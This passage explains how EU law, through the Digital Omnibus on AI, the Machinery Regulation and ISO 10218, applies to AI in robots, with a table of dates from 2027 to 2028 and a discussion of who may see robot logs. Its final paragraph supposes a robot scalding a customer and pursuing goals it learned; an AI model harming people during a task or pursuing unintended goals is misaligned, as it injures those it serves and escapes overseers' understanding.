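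Most of these duties won't apply directly to robots that count as machinery. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery into a group of products that follow mainly their own sector's rules. The Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, which leaves these dates:

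| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its version logs |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's documentation and logging rules for high-risk uses in areas such as employment and education |
| 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements for machinery, and the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in certain other regulated products |

The new requirements for machinery will cover only high-risk AI, such as AI that serves as a safety component. Under the Omnibus, AI used solely for automation or convenience has no safety function. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that a system can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. A manufacturer and a regulator could therefore disagree about whether the policy controlling a robot that carries hot tea is a safety component.

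Manufacturers also use technical standards to show that their machines are safe. The main one for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Its first part covers the robot itself, and its second covers the installation around it.

Even when the law requires a record, an outsider may not be able to see it. The Machinery Regulation requires logs of software versions and safety decisions only for proving compliance to a national authority that gives reasons for its request. These provisions give no right to see the logs to the scalded customer or to an independent researcher who wants to find out what the robot learned to pursue.
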